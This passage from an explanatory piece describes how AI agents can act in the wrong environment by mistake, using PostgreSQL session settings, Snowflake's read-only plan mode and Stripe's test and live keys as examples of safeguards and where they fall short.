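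Database connections also hold settings. In PostgreSQL, the session setting `search_path` determines which group of tables an unqualified name belongs to, so `DELETE FROM customers` can empty different tables in different sessions. Writing `staging_copy.customers` specifies the group, but the agent could still be connected to the wrong server. A session's read-only setting may also be lost when the agent reconnects, whereas an account without write permission stays read-only.

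Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* documents a plan mode in which the agent can run only queries that read data or describe its structure. This protects the data from accidental changes but does not ensure that the agent is reading the right database.

Stripe, the payment company, uses different keys for testing and real payments. Test keys begin with `sk_test_` and live keys with `sk_live_`. The server enforces the separation, so a test key cannot charge a real card, and each object the server returns has a `livemode` field that shows whether it is live or test. But programs usually keep the key in an environment variable, so the call itself can look the same in either mode.

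Identifiers catch some of the resulting mistakes. A customer created in testing does not exist on the live side, so an attempt to delete that customer with a live key fails. But creating a customer requires no existing identifier, so if an agent sets up 50 test customers with a live key by mistake, every call succeeds.
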